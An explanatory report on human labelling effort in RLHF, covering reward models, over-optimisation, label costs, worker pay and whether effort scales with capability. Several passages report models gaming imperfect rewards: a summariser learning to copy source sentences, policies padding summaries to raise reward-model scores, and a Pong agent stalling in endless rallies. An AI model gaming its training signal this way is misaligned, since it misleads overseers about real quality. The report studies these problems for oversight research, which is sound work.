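# Human labelling effort in RLHF: why it grows with model capability and how far AI feedback can replace it

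## How human judgements train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of a word across a vast number of web pages, but this alone does not make it do what a user asks. RLHF partly fixes this. People read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Each recorded judgement is called a preference label. Labelling effort means the hours people spend producing and checking these labels, not the money they earn for it.

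RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for one. It also adds slow, expensive human work to an otherwise automated process. One argument is that this work must grow roughly in proportion to the capabilities of deployed models. That claim rests on assumptions rather than measurements, and testing it first requires knowing how labels are used in training.

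### From a choice to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the basic scheme on simulated robots and Atari games. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to define that reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people pick the better of two video clips, each a second or two long. A separate neural network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the reward. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

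*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that later developers of language models followed, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses to serve as examples. The researchers then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate these responses on about 13,000 prompts. This produced a first version of the policy, the name for the language model being trained.

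The policy then produced several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked between four and nine of them at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each ranking yields many labels, though much of the information in them overlaps. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

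In the last stage, the policy answered 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher-scoring answers. Developers can then repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them.

### What the reward model learns

A label records only that someone preferred A to B. To get from there to a score, RLHF borrows a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

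P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

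Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, and a surprising label moves the scores much further than an expected one. The formula allows for disagreement between labelers, which is necessary because InstructGPT's labelers, for example, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. It makes less allowance for mistakes, which people make even when one option is far better, so Christiano and colleagues added an assumption that one response in ten is random.

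Once the reward model exists, it can score any number of new answers without anyone reading them. In one of the 2017 experiments, about 1,300 comparisons guided training over 4 million frames of a driving game. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method reduced human input roughly a thousandfold overall. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million training episodes for the policy. The original form of RLHF therefore already has some decoupling, meaning that labelling effort grows more slowly than the number of answers judged or, in the harder case, than the model's capability.

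A reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones people compared, so it can become less reliable as training changes the language model's answers. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of spreading the same number throughout. In the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

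### Over-optimisation and the divergence budget

Reward models for text can undervalue concise writing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had labelers make small improvements to summaries, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. When the improvement made a summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time and the larger reward model only 63%. A policy trained against that model can raise its score by writing longer summaries, even if the extra words don't help the reader.

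The same researchers trained a series of policies, each pushed harder against an early reward model than the last, and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse while their predicted quality stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is called over-optimisation, which means training so hard against a reward model that its scores rise while real quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

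The usual precaution is a divergence budget, a limit on how far training may move the policy from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. To estimate it, developers calculate how many times more likely each of the trained policy's answers has become since training began, take the logarithm, and average over many answers. They commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so an answer the starting policy was unlikely to write scores well only if its reward outweighs the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues tuned the multiple until the distance settled at a chosen value, which was 6 units for a model that wrote vivid descriptions and 10 for one that wrote cheerful continuations.

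Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall precisely. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the people, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The simplest of their curves is for best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the reward model keeps the top-scoring one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, true quality follows

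R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. Twice the distance is four times the divergence, so a developer who spends four times the best budget has thrown away the whole gain. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve with log d in place of the second d, and uses up far more divergence to get the same effect, which makes budgets hard to compare between methods.

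The constants would differ with human labelers in place of the gold model, but Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same shape with people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) also reports it in newer methods that train directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model.

Penalising a policy for moving away from its starting model has a modest benefit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not improve the quality the policy could reach at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A better reward model did improve it, and more labels were one way to get a better reward model. A developer who wants to train a policy beyond the point where the current scores can be trusted therefore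 has to improve the scores, for example by collecting more human labels.

### When a model makes the choice

The formula doesn't require a person to make the choice in each pair. In AI feedback, another language model (the AI judge) reads the answers and picks one or scores them, and the rest of the process can run as before. RLHF with some or all of its human labels replaced in this way is called RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A reward model also stands in for people, but it learns from choices that people made, whereas an AI judge makes the choices itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues for the change on the grounds that human oversight will remain too expensive to apply to every action in training. It also warns that cheap judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight, and typically weaker than the systems they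 judge. If a judge's verdicts differ from people's in a consistent direction, collecting more of them repeats the error instead of averaging it out.

### Size, capability, use and training

The terms "bigger" and "more advanced" conflate four quantities that affect human effort in different ways. Parameter count is the number of adjustable values in a model. Capability is what the model can do, which testers estimate with benchmarks. Volume of use is how many people use a deployed model and how many prompts it handles. Amount of training is how much computation and data went into making the model.

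Parameter count is a poor guide to the quality of answers. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The labelers were judging how well each model did what the prompt asked, and the smaller model did this better without having more knowledge.

A model's capability can also diverge from how well it learned to predict text in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report of December 2026, gives figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored lower than o1, at 137. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale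 reinforcement learning can raise capability a great deal without changing how well the model predicted text after pretraining. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Volume of use, the easiest of the four to mistake for a driver of labelling effort, does not drive it, because a model trained on a set of labels can then answer any number of people. OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read and rate ChatGPT's answers to real prompts, according to Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so there is nowhere near one hour of labelling per hour of use. Comparing Project Lily with InstructGPT's 40 contractors gives little indication of how fast labelling effort has grown, since the jobs differ and Project Lily may be only one of several programmes. The claim that effort grows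 with capability has to rest on what the model has to learn from the labels, rather than on traffic or parameter count.

### Labelling effort and oversight

Oversight, as distinct from effort, is people's ability to set what a model is trained towards, detect when training departs from that aim, and correct the departure. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment is a good reason not to measure oversight by the number of labels.

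Researchers collected 60,000 labels on summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and the labelers preferred the finished model's summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin (96% of the time on the Reddit posts). The model had learned to copy, and on news articles 98% of its sentences came whole from the source. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Because a copied sentence is quick to check, labelers could work fast by mainly looking for copying. More labels of the same kind would have taught the model to copy more thoroughly. A later check on the Reddit task measured how often two people picked the same summary out of four. Two labelers agreed 46% of the time, two researchers 61%, and a researcher and a labeler only 38%. The labelers seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers'.

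In a worse accident in the same project, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward overnight. Labelers followed their instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings and, because the reward was reversed, the model learned to write nothing else. Nobody who could stop the run was awake. The researchers later suggested giving labelers something like the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota assembly line, which would have added a great deal of oversight for almost no labelling effort.

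A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to the problem and changed how the labelers worked. They sent out comparisons in batches, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a choice between two summaries, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. Labeling took thousands of hours, and the researchers also spent a good deal of their own time keeping the labels in line with the intended goal.

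A small number of labels can be very useful if people are asked the right question. In one of their 2017 robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright. In a single run, these human labels worked better than artificial ones computed from the task's true reward, because the instruction gave useful guidance that the true reward conveyed less well. Choosing which pairs to show people is also difficult. The same researchers picked pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed, and on some tasks this worked worse than picking at random.

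Wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a test on two public sets of human preferences in which researchers reversed the labels that a model disputed, a quarter of one set and a fifth of the other. The number of labels stayed the same, but training on the altered labels raised the share of comparisons won against a baseline from 51.0% to 55.7% on the first set, and from 59.4% to only 60.2% on the second.

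Labels also let developers control only the qualities that labelers are asked to judge. Project Lily's reviewers rate qualities such as flattery, tone and emoji use, but do not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Other teams may well check the facts, but these ratings cannot do much to keep ChatGPT truthful, however many OpenAI buys.

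Before RLHF was applied to language models, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) called the underlying problem scalable oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The real goal is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but users can't spend that long on every training example. The robot therefore learns from signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and isn't penalised for a mess under the rug. The paper proposed combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick, imperfect ones, which is roughly what a reward model does.

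The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats the cost and the difficulty of human evaluation as separate sources of the problem. Difficulty has become more important as models have improved. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. More money and time help with the cost of evaluation but help less with its difficulty. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can still give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

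## What a preference label costs

The human work behind a set of preference labels is the product of five quantities:

H = D × n × k × t × g

H is the labelling effort in hours. D is the number of task areas, such as summarising, coding or answering legal questions, in which the model has to learn what people prefer. Each area has n comparisons, k people judge each comparison, and one judgement takes t hours. The developer collects labels in g rounds because training changes the model's answers.

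Suppose a developer covers 10 areas with 5,000 comparisons in each, asks three people about every comparison, allows two minutes per judgement and runs four rounds. That makes 600,000 judgements and 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Doubling any one term doubles the hours, and doubling all five multiplies them by 32. The formula doesn't imply that any term has to grow. It also uses the same figures for every area, but a legal question takes longer to judge than a joke, so a careful estimate would calculate the hours for each area separately and add them up.

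To turn hours into money, multiply by the hourly wage, w, and add everything else the developer has to pay for:

cost = H × w + recruiting + training + quality control + tools

D depends on what the developer wants the model to do and how far lessons from one area carry over to another. The number of comparisons, n, depends on how varied the area is and how accurate the reward model needs to be. Disagreement between people increases k, and a policy that changes quickly in training increases g.

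The time per judgement, t, ranges from seconds to hours. People comparing clips of Christiano and colleagues' hopping robot needed about four seconds per comparison. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people deciding whether "they" was singular or plural took one to two hours per 100 examples, or about a minute each. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written legal work. They made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 scores against rubrics (written lists of criteria), and the researchers valued their time at $48,500. That is about $16 a judgement and, since the researchers valued every hour at $125 or more, less than eight minutes each on average. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by cancer specialists at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours.

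The client also has some control over t. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, more than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated time said it often wasn't enough. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one contractor said that a client had slashed the time allowed per task and that workers weren't paid for any time over the limit. A developer can lower H this way, but probably gets worse labels.

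Quality control can cost more than the labelling. The crowd workers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* charged $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard many people's answers after paying for them, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Locally recruited students had a higher initial rate, $68.75, but turned out cheaper.

### The 2023 price comparison

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the price of a human preference label with that of an AI one, using the rates of 2023. The task was to read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, 304 words in all on average, and pick the better summary. Google Cloud's labelling service charged $90 to $129 for 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit, so one human label came to

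304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

For the AI judge they used the price of GPT-4, which was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written (a token is a word or part of one). The judge would read 830 tokens of instructions and text and write 61 tokens of reasoning. It would do this twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, because AI judges can favour an answer for its position:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

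Lee and colleagues round this to $0.06. The human label costs nearly 12 times as much.

Both figures are estimates rather than actual bills, because the human labels in the experiments came from existing datasets and the AI labels from Google's own PaLM 2. The paper acknowledges that the estimate omits the cost of training labelers, the difference in price between experts and crowd workers, and the cost of setting up the AI judge. The estimate also assumes only one person per comparison. The researchers used three when they evaluated their finished models, which would have cost $2.01 per comparison at this rate. Google's price was also for sorting a text into a category, which may be quicker than comparing two summaries.

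Converting a price per word to an hourly rate requires assuming a reading speed. At 240 words a minute, a labeler would read the post and both summaries in about 76 seconds. At that pace, $0.67 is equivalent to about $32 an hour, paid to the vendor rather than the labeler. The hourly rate is lower if the labeler stops to think.

### What an AI judgement costs in 2026

AI prices have fallen a long way since GPT-4. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists prices for the GPT-5.6 family from August 2026. With Lee and colleagues' token counts, the same judgement would cost about $0.0005 on Luna, the cheapest of the three models listed, and $0.009 on Sol, the flagship. Sol's price, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page also gives, is promotional, and at the old price the judgement would cost $0.012. The newer GPT-6 Astra is more expensive. An OpenAI rate card lists it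 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so the judgement would cost $0.023.

These calculations assume that the judge writes only 61 tokens each time. Current models can reason at length before they answer, and the customer pays for that reasoning as output. If Sol wrote 2,000 tokens in each pass, the judgement would cost almost 9 cents, more than it would have cost with GPT-4 in 2023.

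*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports actual costs per 1,000 checks of $0.37 for Luna, $0.84 for a DeepSeek model and $4.11 for a Gemini model. Each check tests one answer against one criterion, so grading an answer on ten criteria costs between 0.4 and 4 cents with these models. A model specialised for such decisions cost about one cent per 1,000 checks.

The gap between human and AI prices depends heavily on the task and the judge. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), sorting TikTok comments for hate speech cost $0.083 per label with people and about $0.001 with GPT-5.2, a ratio of roughly 80 to 1. Comments are short and quick to sort, so both prices are lower than for a preference label. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd workers marked which features a text praised or criticised for a total of £0.41 per example,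 or about $0.18 each. Allowing 10,000 tokens per example, the paper estimated a price of $0.0025 for a model on the researchers' own hardware but $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, about twice the price of one person.

Cheap labels can also be poor value. Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (*HRLAIF*, 2024) paid ¥0.32 for GPT-3.5 to compare all 36 pairs among nine answers, while having three people label a single pair cost ¥6.3. (They put the human cost of all 36 pairs at about ¥150, although 36 times ¥6.3 is ¥227.) But when people checked a sample of the AI labels, only 59% were right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

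### An hour of an expert's time

At $0.67 each, 100,000 human labels cost $67,000. Judgements that take an expert an hour cost far more. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, reported in September 2026 that average pay at Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and engineers to train AI models, was $111 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 one-hour judgements would cost $11.1 million in wages, about 166 times as much as the $0.67 labels.

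Most of the difference in cost comes from time. An hour is 47 times as long as the 76 seconds it takes to read a post and two summaries, while the hourly rate of $111 is only three and a half times the rate of $32. The one-hour figure is an assumption, and a high one. At the $16 per judgement in *JudgmentBench*, 100,000 legal judgements would cost $1.6 million.

In another respect, $11.1 million is too low, because the $111 behind it is what a worker earns, while the $0.67 is what a customer pays. Sacra, an investment research firm, says that 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to its contractors, so customers pay about 1.4 to 1.7 times the wage. That would bring the bill to between $16 million and $19 million, not counting any checking by the developer's own staff.

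Reported figures for the average wage vary. Mercor claimed $86 an hour on its website in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and gave a figure of $105 in May, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. By late 2026 its home page listed an "average contracted rate" of $90, which would make the wages $9.0 million. The average changes with the mix of people under contract, so a change in it is weak evidence that any particular expert's pay has risen or fallen.

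An AI judge also costs more when there is more to read, but the cost stays small. If the material ran to 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, having Sol read it twice would cost $0.80. At that rate, 100,000 judgements would cost $80,000, plus the cost of the judge's output. The saving is worthwhile only if the judge can assess the work competently.

### Advertised pay and actual pay

Most published pay figures come from job adverts. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. Pay for similar work varies widely between platforms. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, so there is hardly a standard rate for experts.

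PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's report of some of the highest offers, with adverts of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. According to Dagens PS, more typical adverts on Mercor offer doctors $110 to $250 and lawyers $60 to $150. Generalists who rank AI answers do the work closest to ordinary preference labelling, and Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* guide puts their pay at $12 to $25, a range also drawn largely from listings.

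Contracts are better evidence of pay. Deel, a company that handles payroll and contracts for employers, counted more than 70,000 AI trainers in 2025. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that 30.3% of them earned $15–20 an hour, 19.1% earned $50–75 and only 6.1% earned $100 or more. According to Deel's *State of Global Hiring Report*, these figures come from contracts active on its platform that year, so they show agreed rates and leave out anyone who works through other channels. Rates can also drop without the work changing much. A Meta project that employed about 5,000 labelers at its peak paid $21 an hour, and when it ended, Mercor offered them a very similar project at $16, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*.

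Workers themselves report even lower pay. The data workers surveyed in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reported a median of $15 an hour. Two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. The survey recruited volunteers through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British student who took a $15-an-hour job with the platform Outlier. Over three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 of unpaid training, so he effectively earned $11.25 an hour. The gap between promised and actual pay may be wider in Sweden and Finland. Dagens PS cites a company that promised Swedish-speaking labelers at least €26 an hour, and workers on LinkedIn who describe pay as low as €3.

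Generalist labellers earn roughly $15 to $25 an hour, and experts often earn $75 to $200, though the expert figure relies more on job adverts. Training time counts as labelling effort even when it is unpaid, so an estimate of H based on a developer's wage bill will be too low.

### When labelers disagree

Two careful people often choose different answers. One may have misread something, or the answers may be about equally good, or one person may want a short reply and the other a thorough one. Asking more people corrects misreadings and reveals differences in taste, but it can't settle those differences.

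Lee and colleagues had three people rank each set of answers and measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They got 0.6 to 0.7, which they call reasonable. With three people, this means the average correlation between two people's rankings was only 0.4 to 0.55.

How much a second and third opinion help can be worked out roughly from InstructGPT's labelers, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Assume that every comparison has a right answer, that each labeler finds it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

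p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives p of about 0.84. A majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93

and a majority of five with probability 0.97. The second and third labelers together add nine percentage points of accuracy, and the fourth and fifth add less than four.

The developer could have spent those extra judgements on new comparisons instead. A reward model learns patterns from thousands of labels, so random mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. As a rule of thumb, a label that is right with probability p carries about (2p − 1)² as much information as a perfect one. A single InstructGPT label would then be worth 0.46 of a perfect label, and the majority verdict of three people 0.74. Three people each judging a different comparison would supply 3 × 0.46, or 1.38. If new comparisons cost nothing to produce, having three people label different ones is therefore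 nearly twice as good as having them all label the same one.

New comparisons aren't always free, however, because someone may have to write the prompt, gather the documents or run a model for hours to produce the answers. Under the same assumptions, using three people per comparison is better once preparing a new comparison costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a judgement. If the developer asks a third person only when the first two disagree, the majority verdict is the same but takes an average of 2.27 judgements instead of 3. Repetition is then worthwhile once preparing a new comparison costs slightly more than one judgement. One person per comparison is usually enough for chatbot answers, which a model writes in seconds, but it is worth having several people judge a legal problem that took a lawyer a day to devise.

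Paying more than one person to label some of the same comparisons is worthwhile in any case, because otherwise the developer can't measure agreement and will struggle to spot careless workers. Labels used to test a reward model or an AI judge need more care than training labels, since there are fewer of them and each mistake distorts the score of every model tested with them.

The calculation fails when labelers make the same mistake. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment, a third labeler would probably have favoured the copied sentences too. It also fails when there is no right answer. If 60% of people prefer short replies and 40% prefer long ones, the majority in a large enough group will choose "short" every time, and a reward model trained on these results will treat the preference as unanimous. Single labels, or a record of every vote, preserve the 60–40 split, and the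 Bradley–Terry formula needs that split to estimate how strong the preference is.

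## Why effort is expected to grow with capability

Labelling effort is expected to grow with capability because a more capable model raises four of the terms in the formula H = D × n × k × t × g. It can do more kinds of work, so there are more task areas in which it has to learn what people prefer (D). Its answers are longer and more complicated, so people need more time to judge each one (t). Its mistakes are rarer, so people have to read more answers to find one (n). It also writes differently from its predecessor, so labels on the predecessor's answers become less useful and the developer has to collect new ones (g). A reward model can't replace these new labels, because it is reliable only on answers like the ones people compared. On this view, doubling what a model can do should roughly double the hours of human labelling it needs.

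Many researchers expect effort to grow, but a brief search found no published statement that it grows linearly, so the linear claim is best read as a precise version of a common intuition. *Scaling human feedback*, a Stanford University work on making feedback cheaper, comes closest. It predicts rising demand for "more and increasingly specialized human data" as models scale and take on a wider range of tasks, but it gives no rate and treats bigger models and wider use as a single trend. The survey *AI Alignment* also discusses the cost of human evaluation, but doesn't estimate how that cost changes as models improve.

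### When the relation would be linear

Let C stand for capability, and suppose that each term in the formula grows as some power of it: D as C^a, n as C^b, k as C^c, t as C^d and g as C^e. Then

H ∝ C^(a + b + c + d + e)

and effort is proportional to capability only if the five exponents add up to one. An exponent of 0 means that a term stays the same when capability doubles, 1 means that it doubles too, and 0.5 means that it rises by 41%. A negative exponent means that it falls.

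Linear growth is therefore a fairly special case. It requires either one term to grow in proportion to capability while the others stay flat, or several terms to grow more slowly and combine to give proportional growth, and there is no obvious reason to expect either. If the number of task areas and the time per judgement each grew in proportion to capability, effort would grow with the square of capability, so a tenfold rise in capability would take a hundred times the hours.

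The claim also depends on how capability is measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general score on a different kind of scale. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success.

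If a model's time horizon grows tenfold, then by that rule its ECI rises by about 17 points, for example from 150 to 167. The developer needs ten times as many labelling hours if effort is proportional to the time horizon, but only 11% more if effort is proportional to ECI. Both relations are linear in "capability", so the word means little without a stated scale. The time horizon is more useful here because it is measured in hours of work, and somebody may have to check that work.

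### More task areas

D is the number of areas in which a developer has to collect separate labels, not the number of subjects a model can discuss. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its training data. If training on some subjects carries over to others that well, a new subject adds little to D.

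Meta's work on Llama 2-Chat, an assistant it released in 2023, gives a rough idea of how well a reward model trained mainly for one aim carries over to a very different one. Meta trained one reward model mainly to judge helpfulness and another mainly to judge safety. On pairs of answers that people had compared for safety, the safety model picked the same answer as the labeler 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On pairs compared for helpfulness, the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the helpfulness model had almost nine-tenths of the safety model's advantage over chance on safety, while the safety model had just under half of the helpfulness model's advantage on helpfulness. Each model had trained on some data of the other kind, so the true carry-over is probably lower.

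Entering a new area is also often a business decision. A model can become more capable without entering one, for example by learning to handle longer programming tasks. A developer who starts selling an existing model to hospitals may immediately need a new set of labels, even though the model hasn't changed. Capability and the number of areas probably rise together over several years, since developers wait until a model is good enough before selling it to hospitals, but this is weak support for a proportional relation.

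### Longer work to check

Time per judgement is the term with the best claim to grow in proportion to capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year that comes to

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

so the tasks a model can complete half the time become about ten times as long. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

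Suppose checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it. A one-hour task then takes six minutes to check, and a 27-hour task takes 2.7 hours. A year later, at METR's rate, checking the longest tasks would take 27 hours each. Most prompts are far shorter, but a few long ones can account for most of the total checking time. If 95% of judgements take two minutes and 5% take 2.7 hours, the average is ten minutes. If only the long judgements become ten times longer, the average rises to 83 minutes.

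The tenfold figure is sensitive to the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days with a new set of tasks, down from 109 days with the old set. An 89-day doubling time means about 17-fold growth a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Lengthening or shortening a 3.6-month doubling time by 10% gives growth of about eightfold or thirteenfold a year. The horizons themselves are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used stronger people on harder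 tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

Horizons measured inside AI companies are much shorter. According to Naam, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend gives estimates 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. Part of the gap may be because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work.

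The growth rate inside companies is harder to estimate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates that, between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a fixed success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. At METR's rate it would have nearly quadrupled, which these figures don't rule out. Naam looks at 80% success and finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. A developer who needs reliable work may therefore see t rise more slowly than one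 who accepts 50% success.

METR's tasks also come mostly from work that needs the fewest preference labels, such as programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by having software check its answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If time horizons have grown fastest on tasks that software can check, tenfold a year is probably too high for work that people have to judge.

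Software can't do all the checking, even in programming. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents also need close supervision because assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

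### Checking can be quicker than doing

The assumption that checking takes a fixed share of working time is much less certain than METR's trend. For example, a person can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that several proposals for supervising advanced models share the idea that evaluation should be easier than generation. He adds that AI assistance can make the person's part easier still.

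Some work takes nearly as long to check as to do. If a model audits a program and reports no security flaws, the only way to be sure is to audit it again. A reader can see within minutes whether a literature review is well written, but has to open the sources to find out whether it describes them correctly. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the ratio of checking time to working time changes as tasks get longer, so the exponent d could be anywhere between 0 and 1, or higher for work that is hard to break into parts.

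If checking time grows with the square root of task time, a task ten times as long takes only 3.2 times as long to check. After two years at METR's rate, tasks would be about a hundred times as long, and checking them would take ten times as long under the square-root assumption, or a hundred times as long if checking remained a fixed share of task time.

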